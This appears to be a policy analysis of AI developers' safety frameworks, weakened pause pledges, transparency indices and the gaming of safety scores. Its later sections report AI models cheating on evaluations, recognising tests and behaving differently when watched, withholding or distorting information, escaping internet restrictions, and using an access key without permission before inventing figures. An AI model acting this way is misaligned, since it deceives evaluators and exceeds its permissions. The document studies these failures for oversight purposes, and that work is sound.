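Buyers seldom insist on measures that protect other people, but developers might still improve if they felt pressure to match their rivals' safety measures. Anthropic has relied on this idea more openly than any other company. When it published the first safety framework, in September 2023, it hoped that other developers would write similar ones. Many did, but some have since weakened their frameworks, and a few developers have never written one.

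### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, such as useful help with biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause development and deployment until it did.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By GovAI's count, eleven companies besides Anthropic have now adopted one.

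This sequence fits the claim that Anthropic's policy put pressure on rivals to act, but they had other reasons too. METR had helped to design this kind of policy and was promoting it across the industry in 2023. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and governments also organised the Seoul promises. OpenAI might have written a framework that winter even if Anthropic hadn't. The resemblance between the documents is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than their timing is, and GovAI reports that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

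The best-known explanation of such copying comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who argued in 1983 that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful partners demand certain practices. Managers who don't know what works imitate organisations that seem successful. Professionals who trained together, or who move from one employer to another, take the same ideas with them. All three pressures probably acted on AI developers, through the summits, Anthropic's example and the small group of safety researchers who advised several companies.

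The theory predicts that organisations will become more similar, but not necessarily better. In a race to the top, each developer tries to do more than the last, whereas a developer that is only copying will stop once it resembles the others. It may also copy a weaker rule as readily as a stronger one.

Developers can also copy a measure on paper without changing how they work. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations look legitimate by adopting the formal structures that outsiders expect, such as a policy or a department, while keeping those structures away from their daily work. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did even less. Both promised frameworks in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute found in the summer of 2026 that neither had one. xAI does have a framework, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing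 the model.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and explained what it thought the earlier ones had achieved. Anthropic (2026) says the company had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments of the danger, and that governments would be helping to coordinate the most demanding safeguards by the time models needed them.

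Anthropic thought the first two had mostly worked. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, it had built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It put the standard into effect in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It also noted that some companies had built similar classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took about eight. California, New York and the European Union had started to require frameworks by law.

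Anthropic had largely failed to persuade others because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly ask the rest of the industry to act on a danger it was unsure of.

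Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and had turned to competitiveness and growth. The next safeguards looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

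Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards for future models and let the company lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are shown to be more effective, provided that the cost is comparable.

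Anthropic's account of its failures is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent failures, although these also helped Anthropic justify a change it wanted. Its claim to have influenced rivals calls for more caution, because the assessment doesn't try to separate Anthropic's influence from that of METR or the governments. The assessment also mostly counts published frameworks, which show only that companies were willing to write them.

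### Whether the pledge to pause was a promise

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the work on the new version. He defended the change by arguing that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of such policies. He said they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that the law could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

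Karnofsky also thought that rigid promises could do harm, because a company that makes one before it understands the problem may later have to spend a great deal on work that adds little safety. In his view, the most useful goals are ambitious but achievable, as protection against jailbreaks on weapons topics had been. To meet that goal, Anthropic had to build classifiers into its products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and persuade partners selling its models to run them too. He believed the company wouldn't have managed this without something like the policy. He didn't see the higher security levels as the same kind of goal, because reaching them in time could have meant pausing for years.

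He also argued that a lone pause would achieve little in the current political climate. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepted that a pause might be right in some future situation, but didn't think anyone could specify that situation well enough in advance to promise to pause. He doubted that any leading company would really stop on its own, and preferred to admit this early.

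Critics answered that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. Some recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and said that people had relied partly on this when choosing jobs or deciding whether to support the company. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a commitment to act alone, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises.

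The wording of the earlier policies gives each side some support. In the first version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it widened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A close reader of that version would have known that the pledge was conditional. But the exception was in a footnote, and the headline promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

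The critics have the better argument about trust. Outsiders couldn't force Anthropic to keep its pledge, so only the embarrassment of breaking it held the company to it. If people accept that a company may drop a promise whenever it explains itself well, its next promise will constrain it less. Karnofsky's argument about honesty is also reasonable, because keeping an empty pledge would have misled people for longer. Williams and Freund at GovAI were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it, particularly because they valued the transparency of the new roadmap and risk reports. They worried less than others about losing the pledge because they had already thought a pause unlikely and because the exception had always made the pledge conditional.

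Anthropic lost little standing, at least on the AI Safety Index. Its overall score barely moved, and it still had the best grade for its framework. Changes to the index make it hard to isolate the effect of the broken pledge, but a rival looking at the ranking would have seen little reason to fear breaking its own pledge.

### Four companies weaken their pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

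Leading companies had started to make their promises depend on one another well before Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, much as DiMaggio and Powell would predict of organisations watching the same few rivals. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Anthropic's own wider exception was older still. GovAI had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to lower their own standards without adding anything in return, but the timing doesn't support a simple account in which Anthropic retreated and the others followed.

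Promises to match a rival's safeguards can keep standards high or low, depending on where the developers start. If two developers make such promises to each other and both start with strong safeguards, neither can weaken them first without breaking its promise. If both start with weak safeguards, they can keep their promises without ever improving. Anthropic's change of starting point therefore matters more than its new promise to match its rivals, unless a developer is willing to move first.

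Developers sometimes move first, as Anthropic did on embedded evaluators before OpenAI followed. A pause would be a much greater sacrifice, and no developer has volunteered to begin one. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that everyone could verify. They didn't say what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

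Legal requirements are harder for companies to abandon. Five companies have published fuller frameworks, which the institute links to approaching deadlines in American and European law. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document that regulators rely on. These laws mostly require companies to have a framework and follow it, but let them decide much of what it contains, so the laws can keep frameworks in place without making them demanding.

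### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Frameworks are hard to compare numerically because each company writes its own and changes it when it likes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, provides the best numerical record of how developers react to being measured. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the large models they build, with one point for each indicator, such as whether the developer reveals how much computing it used for training or which outside groups tested the model before release.

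The indicators fall into three groups: what goes into the model, including data, labour and computing; the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and how people use it and with what effects. As with STREAM, a high score shows openness rather than safety.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on publicly available information and let them contest the results before publication. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators but collected the evidence by asking 19 developers for reports, which 14 agreed to provide. The researchers scored the reports, discussed the results with the companies by email and in meetings, and published the final reports. The average rose to 58.

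In the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average fell to about 40. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had rewritten the indicators and scored a different set of 13 companies, so the three averages aren't directly comparable. The table includes only the six companies in all three editions. It combines the 2023 scores, the changes that the later papers report, and the 2025 scores that Stanford HAI lists.

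| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

These six companies gained 18 points and then lost 11, for a net gain of 7. The average for all companies overstates the fall, but the six did become less transparent by the index's changing standard. Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom.

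### How much of the rise was real

Much of the rise in 2024 came from new disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers revealed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that hadn't been public before. If each had earned a point, they would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise. The rest could have come from the different set of companies, disclosures made between the two editions, or public information that the first search missed.

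The companies published this information in reports that the researchers had asked them to write, so the link to the index is unusually direct. Some also developed internal procedures for preparing the reports. But the response was uneven. The eight developers in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 and OpenAI gaining one. Without AI21 Labs, the average gain would have been about 15.

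Some of the points were also easy to earn. Several companies got credit on questions about the people who create training data by explaining that they didn't use such labour. This is useful to know, but earning the credit didn't require the companies to treat anyone better. Others revealed for the first time how much computing went into their main models. Competitors might value that information, so these companies risked more by disclosing it.

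Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the index "likely contributes" to greater openness, since companies rarely explain why they change. They point to an older study with a better comparison. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some groups than for others. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, those three companies had greatly reduced the gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had started with.

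The result suggests that publishing a company's failure can lead that company to fix it. It gives less support to the idea that rivals will follow without being tested. Amazon and Kairos could read about their competitors' problem but didn't close their own gaps. The comparison covers only five companies, but it counts against any plan in which a steward tests a few leading developers and expects the rest to improve too.

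### How much of the fall was real

Much of the 2025 fall in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Without them the overall average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the 17-point drop. Five developers that were scored in 2024 had also left the index.

The 2024 average also overstated openness because it included only companies that agreed to write a report. The researchers contacted xAI that year but didn't get a report, so it had no score to lower the average. In 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and when six important ones didn't provide a report, they collected the evidence themselves and scored them. Those six, which included Anthropic and Mistral as well as the four newcomers, averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own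 reports averaged 54. Companies willing to write a report are probably more open anyway, but they can also point to facts that a search might miss.

The new indicators also lowered some scores. Under the old list, developers earned separate points for disclosing a model's input format, output format, size, components and architecture. Under the new one, they earn a single point for disclosing all the basic properties and another for describing the architecture in detail, so a developer that withholds one basic property may lose credit for several that it discloses. The new list also includes harder questions, such as how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests of its abilities, which no company answered adequately.

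Separating this effect from a real loss of openness would require scores for the 2025 models on the old list. Some of the loss is clearly real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, and a year later it no longer did. Wan and colleagues report other cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it used to publish. But they can't attribute all of Meta's 29-point fall, or Mistral's 37-point fall, to new secrecy.

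Changing the questions was reasonable, and the researchers had announced in 2023 that they would. Developers now train models on data that other models produce, for instance, and an index that ignored this would gradually measure the wrong things. But if an index is meant to press companies to improve, they need to be able to see whether they have. The researchers could have made this possible by scoring a few models on both the old and new questions in a year when the questions changed.

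The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. This matches what people who choose models at work told Hardy and colleagues, and it looks more like copying than competing. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The other two companies at the top, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, which may care more about documentation. None of the three led in capability, so the leading laboratories could ignore their example without losing the standing they cared about most.

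### Refusing to take part

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't respond to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. It was the first time since the index's first edition that xAI hadn't responded. The company also stayed out of the transparency index in 2024 and is missing from MLCommons' published grades.

Not answering the survey slightly lowers a company's grade, because answering is one of the institute's indicators. But it can also spare the company criticism of its internal practices, such as OpenAI received when it disclosed the timing of its outside tests. A developer near the bottom of the ranking may reasonably expect full answers to bring it more bad publicity and only a slightly better grade.

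Mistral told Axios that it objects to the index because its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so its customers choose the safety controls. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

The objection is partly right. The institute's indicators include whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard for a company that gives the model away. Safety benchmarks can also understate how safely a finished product behaves. A bank or hospital using Mistral's models could add an output filter like the one that raised the models' AILuminate grades. It would be fairer to report results with and without typical safeguards, and to credit open developers for letting outsiders study the whole model.

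But this doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and Mistral failed all three domains that cover these matters. Even without the current harms domain, where benchmarks and protection against retraining count, Mistral's average on the other five could be no higher than about 0.4, which is still an F. The transparency index also suggests that open weights don't explain most of the result. Two developers with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs, were among its top three, while Mistral scored 18 for Medium 3, which the index didn't class as open.

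Open weights also strengthen the case for testing. When somebody finds a new danger, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but a developer that has released the weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Mistral's argument works well for a business that wants to control its own chatbot, but badly for someone who downloads a model to remove the controls. Mistral raises a serious question about who should decide what is safe, but it could publish its own tests and still object to other companies setting the rules.

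### A release that a test stopped

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is right, a poor alignment result kept a leading developer from releasing a model it had been preparing to sell.

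The test affected a central business decision, which is the opposite of the detached policy that Meyer and Rowan described. The case also complicates the argument about pledges, because OpenAI had already made its requirements more flexible when it held this model back, whereas Anthropic gave up its pledge without ever announcing a pause under it. The wording of a company's promise seems to be a weak guide to how the company will respond to a bad result.

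The same test result might have had less effect a year earlier, however. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another agent had got past the company's internet restrictions only days before the report. A second public failure could have brought legal trouble as well as embarrassment. The decision also did not take OpenAI out of the competition for long. By December AISI was publishing results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

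The case also offers little evidence that developers press one another to be safer. OpenAI was responding to its own test and recent accidents. Outsiders learned of the result through the press, and because OpenAI hadn't published its score, rivals couldn't try to beat it.

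## How safety scores are gamed

Once a developer publishes a safety score, its rivals can beat it by making their models safer, but there are easier ways to raise a score. A developer can mislead with accurate scores by reporting only its best benchmarks or by presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. It can also inflate the score itself. Sometimes a score becomes misleading without anyone intending it.

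### Picking the best of many private tries

The best-documented case concerns Arena's ranking of capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and then publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for work with images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

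Arena estimates each rating from a limited number of votes, so every rating contains some luck. A developer that keeps the highest of several ratings is partly choosing the luckiest. Suppose that *n* versions of a model are equally good and that each rating has a standard error of *σ* points. On average, the highest rating will be too high by:

Expected excess = σ × m(n)

Here *m(n)* is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 27 draws it is about 2.0. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. The excess is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few versions.

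Ten points is a realistic standard error. LMArena, as the company was then called, set a minimum of 1,000 votes in its September 2025 policy. If a model wins half of 1,000 votes, its score has a standard error of about 11 points. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of one another, so a chance error of this size could move a developer from fourth place almost to first.

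Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same small model twice without telling Arena, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

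Arena replied that the identical models' ratings were within each other's margins of error. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that keeps the higher rating is taking advantage of the margin of error. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as there is room for and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine that year.

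The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is more believable than the simulated ones.

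New votes gradually remove the effect of luck from a score. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the first 1,000, an excess of 20 points shrinks to about 7. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until those 2,000 votes had come in. But developers announce their ratings at launch, and few readers will check again a month later. Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main problem, that companies could quietly drop their bad scores. Arena's April 2026 policy still allowed developers to test several versions privately.

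Private testing has a legitimate use, because versions often differ in quality and voters can help a developer find the best one. The published rating then reflects both real improvement and some luck, and a reader can't separate the two without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

The same selection can distort a safety score even more. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally safe, and each gives harmful answers to 1% of requests. On a test with 1,000 prompts, a version will fail ten times on average, but the one with the fewest failures will typically fail five or six times. The developer can release that version and report a failure rate slightly more than half the true one.

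### Training on the test

A model does better on test questions it was trained on. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post test questions and answers. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on parts of SWE-bench Verified in this way.

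Training on material that only resembles the test can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Another AI model then judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Comparisons won on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |
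|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at answering the kind of prompt Arena's users write, and slightly worse on the exam. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set with no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Still, Arena-Hard ranks models in nearly the same way as Arena's voters do, and the live test also repeats some prompts. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

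Training on safety prompts is harder to judge because developers also use it to repair a model. If a test shows that a model gives away private data, its developer should train it to stop. The repair has worked if the model also protects the data when a user words the request differently, but the model may have learned only to refuse the published prompts. Testers can check by using prompts the developer has never seen. MLCommons, for instance, could compare a model's results on AILuminate's practice prompts with its results on the secret ones.

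### Cars strengthened on one side

Manufacturers can also raise a score by improving a product only in the situation that testers measure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced its small-overlap crash test. A car drives into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, hitting it with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. Most of the car's main front structure misses the barrier, so the passenger compartment absorbs much of the impact. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then received the top rating, Good.

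IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that the institute had rated Good for driver-side protection. One would have been rated Good again, three Acceptable, two Marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, Poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. The difference for the Nissan Rogue was 10 inches.

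Only these two cars looked different on their left and right sides with their bumper covers off. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side. Their manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side, which inspectors couldn't have detected by looking.

The manufacturers may have acted in good faith. Every car on the road has a driver, and the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. But a buyer could easily assume that a Good rating covered the passenger too.

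The institute also ran an older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other car, and both did well. It explained that many models are sold worldwide and must pass this older test in countries where the driver sits on the right. Only the institute ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides against it.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. None of the midsize cars in an early round had a structure rated Poor or Marginal, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Now nearly every vehicle the institute tests does well on both sides.

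The driver's rating did predict deaths in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared the ratings with American crashes from 2012 to 2020. Compared with drivers of cars rated Poor, drivers were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash if their car was rated Good, 11% if it was rated Acceptable and 5% if it was rated Marginal. Most of the benefit therefore came before a car reached the top rating.

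Safety benchmarks for AI also leave some cases untested. For instance, a developer could improve its AILuminate grade without changing how its model behaves in Hindi or late in a long conversation. The two crash tests suggest that several testers with different methods can limit this. Having many safety benchmarks makes developers hard to rank, but it also makes it harder to prepare a model for only one of them.

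### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways.

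| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Its test has too few long tasks to measure such a model well. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

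The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, that gap represents more than two and a half years of progress. Depending on the rule, Sol is either slightly behind or far ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR kept to its usual rule and also published the results under the alternatives, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. A developer that ran the same test privately could choose its rule after seeing the results. It could even report its model's horizon as 270 hours to customers and 11 hours to regulators.

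Stewards sometimes have good reason to change a rule after a test has begun. In October 2026 Arena changed how it detects failed commands in a test of AI agents, because the old method had counted some correct commands as failures. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change and the reason, so readers can tell why a developer's score has moved.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety score can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers can partly measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, because many models write out their reasoning before they act and sometimes write that the situation looks like a test. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down, so counting these statements probably understates how often it happens.

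*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests checked whether an agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming product. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, between 57.0% and 83.7% of test runs contained a remark about being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

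These six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, contrary to the usual worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test. Many had misunderstood the test's purpose. Models that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for an attacker's trick. Telling the models what the test measured changed their scores significantly, but telling them only that they were in a test did not. A false explanation lowered their scores. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

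*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post its author calls very tentative, describes a test that gives a model an opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when peralice told it that it was taking part in a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without being told and 53% when told. On a larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. Anthropic could have advertised this as a threefold lead in honesty. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task, and peralice thought it lied and exaggerated about as much as Opus 5.5.

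Differences in awareness can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *u* of real cases, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be:

Measured rate = (1 − r) × u

Suppose one developer's model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 1%. If a rival's model misbehaves in 3% of real cases but recognises only 20% of tests, its measured rate is 2.4%, so the more dangerous model gets the better score. The results from OpenAI show that measured rates can also be too high, so testers can't correct every score by the same amount.

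Developers have become more open about this problem. OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that extra training had reduced the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that the model might also have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

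OpenAI published the latest statement, *How we measure alignment*, on 3 December 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily than the last, and that a setting realistic enough for one may look artificial to the next. The company could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a very good safety score alone can't show whether a model is safer or better at hiding its faults.

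### Why users seldom catch an inflated safety score

Users soon notice when a model is weaker than its score suggests. In April 2025 Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to please voters and that differed from the one people could download. A few days later, after questions from users, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said that Meta should have been clearer, and added the downloadable version to its tests (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

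An inflated safety score can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a developer claims that its model does serious harm once in a million conversations, when the true rate is once in 100,000. A business that has 1,000 conversations with the model has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, so almost no customer would suspect the tenfold error. A developer that handles a million conversations a day could expect ten failures a day instead of one. It would discover the error quickly if it looked, but it has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

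A gamed safety score has worse consequences than a gamed capability score. A customer who buys a weak model loses some time and money before changing supplier, but one who trusts an unsafe model may give it access to private files or switch off other protections, and the people it harms may never have used it. Some safety faults, such as needless refusals, are easy to notice. For most others, someone has to check the score before people rely on it.

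### Hidden tests and outside testers

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them for a while. But testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer, so they become less secret over time. Stewards can deal with this by replacing the questions regularly. They also need new tests because models get better at recognising the old ones.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. FutureHouse could dispute answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. A steward can reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it, which lets critics check old grades without helping developers prepare for new tests. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare. The steward can rerun a few old models on the new set to see whether it is harder, but that costs money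 and only works if developers still offer those models.

Outside testers can prevent other kinds of gaming. If one organisation tests every model, each developer gets the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule, which makes the results easier to compare. But Arena's rules allowed private attempts even though it is an outside organisation. Whoever runs a test has to limit how often developers may take it and report how many times they did.

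Access to unreleased models can also limit what testers publish. METR signed a confidentiality agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A test that uses only public models avoids this restriction, but its results come after release.

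### Counting every run and checking real use

The most direct remedy for reporting only the best of many tries is to publish them all. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena ban developers from withdrawing scores and allow each developer perhaps three private versions at a time. A limit of three wouldn't be enough by itself because, with a standard error of 10 points, the best of three equally good versions would still score about 8 points too high. Publishing the number of tries would help more, because readers could then estimate the excess and subtract it.

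This would make scores more comparable, but developers might respond by doing more testing in private, where nobody counts the runs. The rule could also make a careful developer look bad, because a company that tests its model every week during training will have many poor early results, while one that tests only once, before launch, will have none. Stewards would therefore have to separate results for unfinished models from results for models the developer might have released. Some safety results also contain details that could help an attacker, so a developer can reasonably publish the score and the number of runs without publishing every transcript.

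Comparing scores with incidents in real use is the strongest check, as the crash study shows, because a developer can't do better on it by preparing for a test. It is also the most useful response to evaluation awareness. OpenAI found the gap between its tests and real use only because it had records of both, and Hsu and Arnesen say the company has started tracking that gap.

Developers have begun to publish reports of some incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model was looking for financial figures and used an exposed access key without permission. It failed to find the figures and made some up. OpenAI admitted that it had been publishing such reports less often than it would like, and introduced a system to publish them faster.

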